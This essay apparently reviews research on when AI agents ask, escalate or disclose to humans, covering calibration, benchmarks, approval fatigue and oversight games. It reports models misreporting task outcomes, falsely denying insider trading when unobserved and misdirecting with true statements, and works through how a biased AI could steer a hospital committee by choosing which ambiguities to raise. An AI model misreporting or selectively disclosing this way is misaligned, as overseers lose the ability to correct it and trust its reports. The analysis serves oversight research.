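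GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 percentage points on some loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments. It would therefore refer loans it could have handled and fail to refer comments it was getting wrong.

Overconfidence and a cautious threshold can also partly offset each other. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, but it needed so much confidence to act that it still escalated many cases. If its developer corrected only its overconfidence, it would escalate even more.

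The method infers a model's self-estimates indirectly, by assuming that the model follows the same rule with and without a hint. Without a hint, a model might escalate less only because the prompt contains no mention of possible error. It would then look overconfident whatever its actual self-estimate.

### Telling a model what errors cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. The models should then have escalated whenever their accuracy was below 75%. The table shows how often they made the right choice.

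| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs barely helped unless it could also reason at length before answering. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because Qwen made better predictions but escalated less. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because it still does some reasoning at OpenAI's lowest setting. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

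Further training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the chance of an error by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases in every test, including the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It had learned to decide when to refer a matter if given its accuracy, but not to estimate that accuracy. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the choice depends most on the exact figure, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

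### Measurements on later models

Researchers have since tested much stronger models on longer jobs with missing instructions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave coding agents tasks they could not finish without information from a person. Leading models did well when they had all the information from the start, but none recovered more than a fraction of that performance when they had to decide whether to ask.

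The benchmark's score combines the share of an agent's questions that concern a real obstacle with the share of obstacles it asks about, so over-reporting and under-reporting both lower it. If a task has four obstacles, an agent that asks forty questions to cover them all scores 18%, while one that asks four questions and covers three obstacles scores 75%. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all the models asked fewer questions than the task required. Letting them reason for longer improved their code but didn't make them ask more.

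*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. Simulated users restated each task in their own words, sometimes leaving out a requirement or adding one. The models could ask up to five questions per run but asked only 609 in 3,330 runs, and just 24% of those questions were about something the user had left out.

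Better questions would have recovered only part of what the models lost. Unmentioned requirements accounted for the whole loss in 17% of the cases where a restated request led to a lower score than the original. In 60%, the model had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. An agent told to ask more questions, whether a model or a bookkeeper, may also ask more of the wrong ones. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average completion score on the restated tasks fell from 43.4% to 42.1%.

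Models do better when the instructions specify what to ask about. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The models were told to settle critical details with a simulated client, then build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on a test of what the client wanted, and its software passed every check in 67% of projects. Across the nine models, those that understood their clients better also tended to build better software (a correlation of 0.89), but a stronger model may simply be better at both. The results can't be compared directly with those of the browser study because the tasks differ too much, but at least the best models can gather requirements when told to.

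### How grading can teach silence

A capable model might not ask for clarification partly because it was tested with right-or-wrong grading. This grading always favours a guess over "I don't know" and, as Kalai and colleagues point out, gives no credit for asking.

Their proposed deduction of t/(1 − t) points for an error changes this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and the model has a chance c of being right. A guess then earns, on average,

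c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by (1 − t) reduces this to c − t, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%.

Test scores affect models even when developers don't use them as rewards in training, because developers also use them to choose between models and methods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on the usual measure, the share of questions answered correctly.

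In a test of a simple remedy, each of four leading models answered every question twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. This reduced errors in every model, but it cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing a point for each error, the remedy raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

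The models declined more questions when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better to answer nothing. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that a model got fewer than 75% of its answers right, although it was instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. Stating the rule removes the incentive to guess, but a model that misjudges its own accuracy will still guess too often.

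These findings establish that ordinary tests reward guessing, but it is harder to say how much of current models' silence comes from such tests. *HiL-Bench* offers evidence that rewards can change how a model asks. In that study, a medium-sized model rewarded for asking well got better at both asking and completing tasks, and the gains carried over between software repairs and database queries.

Even a benchmark about serving users can penalise an agent for waiting when it should. In the browser study, some simulated users asked to see a draft before the agent sent anything. The automatic checker counted these tasks as done only if a message was sent, so it marked the agent wrong for stopping. Models lost points on 343 action tasks after a user restated the request, and in 138 of those the agent had been right to stop. A model trained on those grades would learn to send messages without waiting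 for approval. OpenAI's confessions training avoids this conflict by grading a model's admission separately from its answer.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how a coding agent, Claude Code, behaves with real users. Across 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

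Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for stops and interruptions:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
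| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least a third of the stops happened because Claude lacked diagnostic information or access it needed to continue, which had little to do with doubt about what the user wanted. The 32% of interruptions that supplied context or corrections are a rough sign of under-reporting, since Claude could have asked for some of that information, though it could not have known to ask for all of it.

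Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting work, may also affect how often it asks. Another possible reason for the rise is that complex tasks contain more decisions. An agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions would stop more often on these tasks, even if it didn't notice that they were harder.

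The figures come from one company's product, used mostly for programming, in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the conversations by hand. To find out whether Claude asks too much or too little, someone would have to compare its questions with the mistakes it made without asking.

### Approvals that nobody reads

By default, Claude Code also asks the user to approve each action. The product's settings trigger these requests whether or not the model is uncertain. In a later post about trustworthy agents, Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune the requests out when a task needs dozens of actions, a problem often called approval fatigue. The post gives no rate, but the February data show how users respond to the requests over time.

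New users switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Some of the difference may exist because people who like to leave an agent alone are more likely to keep using it.

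A user who turns off an agent's requests for approval is at least delegating openly. Approving them unread is worse, because the record then shows a human check that did not happen. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, two of them harmful, and its user will examine only ten. If the agent asks about all 100 and she examines ten at random, she will catch 0.2 harmful actions on average. If it asks only about the ten most doubtful, and these include both harmful ones, she can catch both with the same effort. Takáts's banks waste their government's attention in much the same way.

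An agent that knows its user is tired should allow for that. In the bookkeeper's formula, suppose a tired owner only glances at the question, using a fifth of her usual attention but catching only a tenth of the errors. Asking is then worth the owner's attention only if the chance of error is above 10%, compared with 5% when she reads carefully.

Approving every action is also inefficient when most mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Plan Mode replaces many small approvals with one decision about the plan. Like the owner who capped her manager's budget, the user sets limits in advance, and she can still intervene while the agent works within them.

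### Several agents and one person

A person who supervises several agents has to divide her attention among their questions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this problem in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search its records for the answer or do other parts of the task, and it can submit a question at any time. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model includes penalties for delay, searching, interrupting her and taking up her time.

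Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the answer is in the records, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. Eventually the agent should stop searching and ask.

An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner. Searching for the answer takes time from that work, whereas the agent can keep working while it waits for a person to reply. It can also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. When the agent should ask therefore depends on more than how uncertain it is.

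The other agents' questions matter too. Suppose the person can answer one question an hour. Agent A has nothing else to do and loses 1 unit of value for each extra hour it waits. Agent B can keep working for two hours without an answer, but loses 3 units for every hour of delay after that. The person should answer A in the first hour and B in the second, because B loses nothing by waiting until then.

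Suppose a third agent, C, joins in exactly the same position as B. If she still answers A first, either B or C has to wait until the third hour, for a loss of 3. If she answers B and C first, A waits two extra hours, for a loss of only 2. A should now come last, although nothing about A or B has changed. For this reason, Wang and colleagues find that no ranking computed for each agent separately can always be right.

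The exact solution becomes impractical with many agents, so the paper proposes a shortcut that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay the other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the shortcut's average cost was 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy and 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules for deciding when to ask. In a smaller study, language models completed all their purchasing tasks correctly, and the shortcut had the lowest average cost in every setting tested.

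These savings come from better timing. In the model, a task cannot finish until the agent has the missing information, so no agent can guess without saying so. A central controller also knows how likely each search is to succeed and makes every decision. Real agents would have to report those chances, and an agent that wanted its own task finished first would have a reason to exaggerate them.

Companies already adjust for crowding in simpler ways. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can change the threshold at which its customer-service agents escalate if staff are short.

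### Error, habit or strategy

When an agent doesn't raise a doubt, its user may suspect that it wants to avoid being overruled, but it may instead be overconfident and unaware that it has anything to report. In the example with three agents, A can hold its question until the third hour because, as Wang and colleagues show, the best policy never needs to submit more than one new question per period. Anyone who read only A's log would see that it took two hours to report a problem, but not why.

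A model can fail to ask without having a motive to stay silent. Grading can train it to guess on tests, and it may go on guessing at work, where nobody is scoring it. *HiL-Bench* found that some agents were confident in false beliefs and did not notice that they were missing information, which looks like a simple mistake. Others detected high uncertainty but kept making mistakes. Miscalibration explains this second group less well. A trained habit of continuing despite doubt would fit, as would an inability to turn a vague doubt into a useful question.

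One result of the browser study looks more like deception. Of the 205 action tasks that lost points, excluding those where the agent was right to stop, the agent's final message misreported the outcome in 75. The simulated users believed the task was done in 55% of those 75 cases, compared with 41% when the message was accurate, and they were also more satisfied. Training models on such ratings would reward misreporting.

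Training could therefore produce false reports, but this does not show that these models intended to deceive anyone. An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded will also misreport. Among all the information tasks that lost points, the misreporting rate ranged from 12% for GPT-6 Astra to 60% for two weaker models. Better models make fewer mistakes about their own work, so error explains this difference more easily than deliberate deception does. The developers of the better models may also have trained them harder to be honest.

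A better test would change only what the agent itself stands to gain or lose. If its chance of error, the consequences for the user and the number of waiting questions all stay the same, an honest but mistaken agent should ask as often as before. The Confidence Game did vary the model's stakes, and the model often hid its doubts, but the prompt had told it to be strategic. The studies of asking described here did not vary the agent's stakes. Miscalibration, crowding and trained habits can explain most of their findings without a motive, though one remains possible.

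### The developer's interest in a human approver

A model's developer has a stake in who decides, even if the model has none. When an agent deletes a customer's files, the company that built it is in a better position if the customer clicked "approve" first. A user who approves code she cannot check may then get the blame, much like the powerless delegates in the experiments on punishment.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes such people in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency.

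A developer with this interest would make its product ask for approval too often. This would be defensive escalation, but the motive would be the developer's. One sign would be requests for approval where the user's judgement adds little. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of the actions its outside customers' agents took on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People were therefore most often involved where their judgement was probably least needed. Anthropic gives two plausible explanations that don't involve blame: approving every step becomes impractical on long tasks, and experienced users, who supervise less closely, may bring the harder ones.

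Developers also have a commercial reason to have their agents ask less, since an agent that keeps stopping is less useful. Anthropic argues against rules that would require human approval of every action, saying they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That position is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company wants approvals mainly to protect itself from blame. But a user who switches on automatic approval has also accepted responsibility for whatever follows, so fewer requests do not necessarily mean more blame for the developer.

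Lawmakers could remove the incentive, just as the owner could for her bookkeeper, by holding the developer equally liable whether or not the user had approved the action. The developer would then have a reason to make its requests few and easy to understand. But the user, who would no longer bear the blame, would have less reason to read them.

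## An AI choosing which ambiguities in its goals to raise

When a coding agent needs a password, it can identify what is missing, and a person can supply it. An AI can also be unsure what its instructions mean, even when it has all the facts.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to decide which patients' records researchers may see. The hospital's ethics committee has told it to release a record only with the patient's consent, and had in mind an adult who reads and signs a form. The AI has read every form in the archive and found cases the committee never considered. Some patients were children when a parent signed for them and are now adults. Others signed before anyone could trace their relatives through a genetic database. These patients consented in one sense but not in another, and the instruction doesn't specify which sense counts. An AI told to avoid "harm" could face the same difficulty.

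The committee sees only the ambiguities that the AI raises, and the AI can't choose them on technical grounds alone. In the bookkeeper's formula, p is now the chance that the committee, if it understood the case, would prefer a different reading from the AI's, and H is how bad the committee would consider the mistake. To estimate H, the AI needs a view of how much consent matters compared with, for example, finding a treatment sooner, and that is one of the things the word "consent" leaves open. The AI therefore has to use its own understanding of the committee's values to decide which doubts about those values to raise.

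Judgements of importance vary a lot even on narrower questions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading language models grade how much various details of medical consultations mattered. The models' agreement was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models given a written rubric reached 0.66, though they were a different pair and graded a larger set of details. Whoever writes such a rubric makes the value judgement in advance, and the committee can do that only for the kinds of case it foresees.

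### What overseers can infer from silence

Once the AI raises an ambiguity, the committee can check the forms itself, so the AI can keep quiet but can't easily lie. The owner of the building firm, by contrast, couldn't check anything her site manager said. Economists call reporting that the audience can check "disclosure", and they usually study it in companies that report to investors. How much an agent discloses depends on whether the audience knows there is something to report.

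Suppose the AI has made one finding and wants the committee to leave it as much freedom as possible. The finding's score, from 0 to 1, is how much freedom the committee would leave the AI after hearing it, and all scores are equally likely. If the AI says nothing, the committee leaves it freedom equal to the average score of the findings the committee thinks the AI could be withholding.

If the committee knows that the AI has found something, it might at first value silence at 0.5. The AI would then raise any finding above 0.5. Silence would now mean a finding below 0.5, so the committee would value it at 0.25, and the AI would raise anything above that. The same reasoning applies at 0.125 and at every lower score, until the AI keeps quiet only about the worst possible finding. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this result, known as unravelling, in 1981.

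Unravelling stops early if the AI may have found nothing, as Dye showed in 1985 and Jung and Kwon in 1988. An AI that has found nothing can't prove it, so an AI with an unwelcome finding can pretend to be in that position. Let q be the chance that the AI has no finding, and let t be the score below which it hides one. Silence then comes either from an AI with no finding, whose average score is 1/2, or from one that is hiding a finding, with an average of t/2. At a score of exactly t the AI must be indifferent between speaking and silence, so

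t = [q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] / [q + (1 − q)t], which gives t = √q/(1 + √q).

This is a special case of a formula in Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*.

| Chance that the AI has a finding | It hides findings that score below | Share of silences that hide something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Even a committee that is 99% sure the AI has found something will never hear about the worst 9% of possible findings. The AI hides more if it is penalised for speaking, for instance by annoying the committee. With a penalty of 0.05 and a 90% chance that the AI has found something, the cut-off below which it stays silent rises from 0.24 to 0.29.

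Real companies disclose more bad news than simple versions of this theory predict. Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises among managers' earnings forecasts. They explain this by supposing that each manager has a cost of disclosure that investors can't see. A manager with nothing to report is then the special case in which that cost is infinite.

Language models also seem to hide more when hiding could work. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which a model had traded shares on an inside tip and then had to tell its manager whether it had received one. The paper reports that when the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for a false "No" was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen. The model's payoff was the same either way. But a false denial goes further than silence, and the size of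 the effect depended on how the researchers framed the situation.

A capable AI searching a large archive will almost certainly find at least one ambiguity, which ought to favour unravelling. But the committee would also have to know how many the AI had found. If the AI raises three ambiguities, the committee can't tell whether it found three or ten. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme in models of disclosure is that unravelling fails when the audience doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more. In one such model, published by Shin in 2003, the sender can reveal any selection of its evidence, much as the hospital's AI can.

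### Ten ambiguities and room for three

Suppose the AI has found ten ambiguities and the committee has time to discuss three. The AI follows its own reading of the other seven. For each ambiguity, the expected number of errors if the AI doesn't raise it is the number of records affected multiplied by the chance that the committee would reject the AI's reading.

| Ambiguity | AI's reading | Records | Chance that the committee disagrees | Expected errors |
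|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does "medical research" include a drug company's? | Release | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| 2. A parent signed for a child who is now an adult | Release | 2,400 | 40% | 960 |
| 3. The patient signed before genetic tracing of relatives | Release | 2,300 | 40% | 920 |
| 4. The patient has died, and the form doesn't mention death | Withhold | 1,800 | 50% | 900 |
| 5. The patient ticked the box but didn't sign | Withhold | 2,200 | 40% | 880 |
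| 6. The patient agreed through an unnamed interpreter | Withhold | 4,300 | 20% | 860 |
| 7–10. Four minor defects, such as a missing date | Withhold | 100 each | 20% | 20 each |

An AI that shares the committee's aims raises the first three. Suppose instead that training has rewarded the AI for completed research projects, so it counts a wrongly released record as 15% less bad than a wrongly withheld one. The question about drug companies then counts as 850, less than the 860 for interpreters, so the AI raises the questions about death, missing signatures and interpreters.

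Everything the AI tells the committee is true. The forms don't mention death, and 1,800 records depend on the answer. But the AI would otherwise have withheld all the records affected by the three questions it raises, so the committee's answers can only lead to more releases. Answers to the three questions it doesn't raise could only have led to fewer. As a result, researchers receive about 12,300 of these records on average, compared with 6,800 if the AI had shared the committee's aims.

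The AI could also raise all ten ambiguities. If the committee can't tell which ones matter until it has discussed them, it may as well pick three at random.

| What the AI raises | Wrongly released | Wrongly withheld | Loss if both errors are equally bad | Loss if a wrong release is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that matter most to the committee | 0 | 2,720 | 2,720 | 2,720 |
| The three that a slightly biased AI prefers | 2,880 | 80 | 2,960 | 5,840 |
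| All ten, of which the committee picks three at random | 2,016 | 1,904 | 3,920 | 5,936 |

If the committee thinks that both kinds of error are equally bad, the bias raises its loss by only 9%. If it thinks that a wrong release is twice as bad as the other error, the bias more than doubles its loss. An AI that was not serving an interest of its own would make the same choice if it sincerely believed that delays to research were the more serious harm, and it could honestly tell the committee that it had picked the most important questions.

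Raising everything does worse than the biased choice in both columns because trivial questions take time from important ones, just as needless reports take the government's time from important ones in Takáts's model. If the committee could dismiss the four minor defects at a glance, the loss in the first column would fall from 3,920 to 2,840. The committee could also ask the AI to rank the ten by importance, but it would then discuss the top three, so the AI would still be choosing what it discussed.

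### Misleading without false statements

Language models sometimes steer people with true statements. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company where four employees let AI agents divide up their work. Private messages showed that two of them, Alice and Carol, wanted to avoid a colleague, Bob, because he had harassed them, but one of the two had to work with him. Their agents had instructions to keep private matters private, and another agent kept asking them for reasons.

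Of 140 agents running on models with downloadable weights, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims. Another 66 misdirected by saying only true things but presenting another reason as the real one. An agent might admit that Alice was unprepared for the task without Bob and call the task a chance for her to learn. The remaining 28 did neither, and most declined to explain.

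Telling the agents never to lie had little effect. With or without that instruction, 28 to 30 of 100 agents made false claims and 34 to 38 misdirected. Many of the misdirecting agents called their behaviour honest in their reasoning. An AI that chose the questions about death and interpreters could also misdirect and call it honest, since an instruction not to lie doesn't cover which truths to mention.

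These figures come from a single scenario, in which the agents had a decent motive for secrecy and someone was pressing them for an explanation. The agents were also choosing which reasons to give colleagues, and an AI choosing which questions to ask its overseers might behave differently. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are available only through their makers, made false claims less often, in 4 and 2 of 20 cases respectively, but Claude Opus 5 misdirected in 11.

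### Games in which an AI defers to a person

Several papers model when an AI would let a person overrule it. The best known, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), describes a robot that aims to give a human what she wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

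Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 to her or −6. If the robot acts at once, she gains 2 on average, and if it switches itself off, she gains nothing. If it waits, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, for an average of 5. In general, if the action is worth U, waiting gives her U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. On average, that can't be worse than always acting or always switching off. A robot whose goal is to serve the human's interests therefore never loses by waiting, provided that she chooses correctly. If she might choose badly and the robot is confident, it may do better to go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

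The human in this game knows what the action is worth once the robot shows it to her, and showing it has no downside. An AI that applied this reasoning to each of the hospital's ten ambiguities would raise them all. That would be right with unlimited time, but with time for only three it leads to the largest loss in the table.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) allow the AI to know things that the human doesn't. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and is worth −1, but new code on the old system crashes the computer and is worth −5.

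If the AI always asks permission without saying which code it has, she refuses on the old system and agrees on the new one, for an average gain of 1. The average gain rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even an AI that shares her aims completely should not always defer. If it could tell her which code it had, it could always leave the decision to her, and they would gain 2.

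Garber and colleagues also prove that allowing limited communication can make the AI's best policy less deferential than it would be with no communication. The hospital's AI faces a similar limit, since it can describe only three of ten ambiguities. This game comes closest to the problem of choosing which ambiguities to raise, but both players want the same thing and know what every outcome is worth. The payoffs therefore determine the best use of a limited message, and neither player has to ask whether the other chose fairly what to say.

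In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study a series of decisions. At each step the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She can correct the AI only if it asks while she is overseeing. They prove that if the AI would gain by acting instead of asking at some step, doing so would not make the human worse off.

This guarantee rests on two assumptions. The first is that a single quantity tracks both players' interests, so that when either player changes their own behaviour, that player's gain equals the change in the quantity. Giving both players the same reward is the simplest way to arrange this. The second is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

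The guarantee weakens if the AI is slightly biased. Suppose each player's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ at every step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. An AI that acts when it should have asked could then cost the human up to

4κ/(1 − γ).

With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 4, or 400 times the bias at a single step. The actual loss may be far smaller.

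Overman and Bayati also show that if the two players can avoid every unsafe action, they have a stable way of doing so with as little oversight as possible. But the players' shared reward relies on a list of unsafe actions that people have written in advance. To write one for the hospital, the committee would have to decide which releases lack consent, and it needs the AI's help to decide that.

The same limitation affects their experiment with language models. They trained a model on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, then tested it on 30 new ones. It asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones. The researchers had decided which steps were risky and built this into the rewards, so the model learned to recognise their classification. (A second language model played the human.)

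In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), both players have private knowledge. In the main example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf. It can see that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so she expects to gain 49 and is happy for the robot to go ahead.

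If she treats a question from the robot as routine, she will say yes unless she already thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. When the robot expects a yes, it doesn't ask, because a question carries a penalty of 100, and the shelf collapses. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard, she will stop the robot when it asks. She may also learn this over time, from accidents or from earlier questions that she ignored.

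Tong suggests asking few questions so that each one is informative, which is a good argument for a limit like the committee's. But the robot considers one plan at a time and shares a single reward with the operator, so it never has to choose between two hazards and gains nothing by pointing out the less important one.

### Auditing what the AI left out

An omission is harder for a reviewer to catch than a false statement, because there is no text to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal documents that AI has drafted. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it is real, but someone must redo the research to discover that a relevant precedent is missing.

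The committee could reserve one of its three slots for an ambiguity drawn at random from those the AI didn't raise. Nobody seems to have tested this. The biased AI would then raise only two questions, about death and missing signatures, and leave the three about releases among the other eight. Each random draw would have a 3 in 8 chance of picking one of those three. If the AI did this every quarter, the committee would have a 90% chance of finding at least one within five quarters.

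When a wrong release is twice as bad as a wrong refusal, the audits would cut the loss from 5,840 to 3,990 if they led the AI to choose as the committee would. If they had no effect on its choices, the loss would hardly change. But if the AI already chose well, the audits would raise the loss from 2,720 to 3,990.

The developer could penalise the AI in training whenever an audit found a more important ambiguity than those it had raised. On its own, this penalty would encourage the AI to raise everything, as fines encourage banks to report too much, but the limit on questions prevents that.

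The larger difficulty is that the committee can draw at random only from a list the AI writes. The closest thing to such a list that anyone has tried is the confessions OpenAI trained its model to write. These separate finding ambiguities from choosing among them, but the model that scores a confession can't easily detect omissions.

Because the archive contains a known number of records, the committee could audit a random sample instead of relying on the AI's list. If the archive held 100,000 records, a sample of 100 taken after the biased choice would include, on average, about three that the AI had released against the committee's wishes. This method works only for common problems, because an ambiguity that affected 50 patients would have about a 5% chance of appearing in the sample, however serious it was. The auditor would also have to notice that "consent" was ambiguous in the sampled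 patient's case, and someone who read the form the way the AI did would see nothing wrong.

### A second AI that looks for omissions

The hospital could have another AI search for omissions, but this approach has worked poorly so far on related tasks. Fox and colleagues removed a known fact from some medical notes and added or altered one in others, then asked language models to compare each note with a transcript of the consultation. A score of 0.5 means that a model was no better than chance at rating the flawed note below the correct one. The models scored 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

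Models did better at finding omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods detected 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Rewording the original question, taking repeated votes on it and tuning it automatically had not produced usable detection. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar weakness in models reviewing answer keys, which caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones.

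An AI reviewer can also report that something is missing when it isn't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists 37 cases in which AI reviewers said a scientific paper had left out something it stated. False alarms like these would use up the committee's three slots.

If a second AI had an independent 37% chance of finding each of the three hidden release questions, it would find at least one of them 75% of the time. That figure is probably optimistic, because a reviewer with a transcript has a list of facts to look for, and no such list exists for the possible meanings of "consent". A second AI with the same training might also share the first one's leaning towards research. It would be more useful if it chose its own three questions without seeing the first AI's selection. Where the two selections differed, the committee would at least know that choosing the questions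 had involved a judgement about importance.

### Questions that the AI must always refer

The committee could also require the AI to raise certain kinds of question, such as any that involve companies, children or genetic data. In the example, these categories cover exactly the three questions that the biased AI did not raise, so the loss would fall to 2,720. This requirement is a limit set in advance, like the cap on the site manager's budget.

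Parts of this approach have some experimental support. Overman and Bayati's model learned to ask at nearly every step the researchers had marked as risky. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' experiments, models given a simple rule could turn it into a working test almost perfectly. Nobody seems to have tried the approach on ambiguities in an AI's own goals.

The committee could strengthen the rule by requiring an entry under every category, even if the entry is "nothing found". *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tested whether language models could spot missing parts of documents, found that they did substantially better when a visible marker replaced the missing text. An empty line on a form would similarly make a missing entry easier to notice. The AI would also have to write something false to hide a question about children, whereas before it could have left the question out. In the experiment with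 Alice and Carol, fewer agents made false claims than misled with true ones, although many (41 in 135) still made false claims.

Categories can also be ambiguous in borderline cases. The AI would have to decide whether a university laboratory funded by a drug firm counts as a company, and a biased AI would tend to decide that it doesn't. Broad categories would reduce this problem but might send the committee far more than three questions. The committee also chose its categories without knowing the archive as well as the AI does. The form would have no line for an ambiguity that nobody foresaw, so the AI could leave it out without writing anything false.
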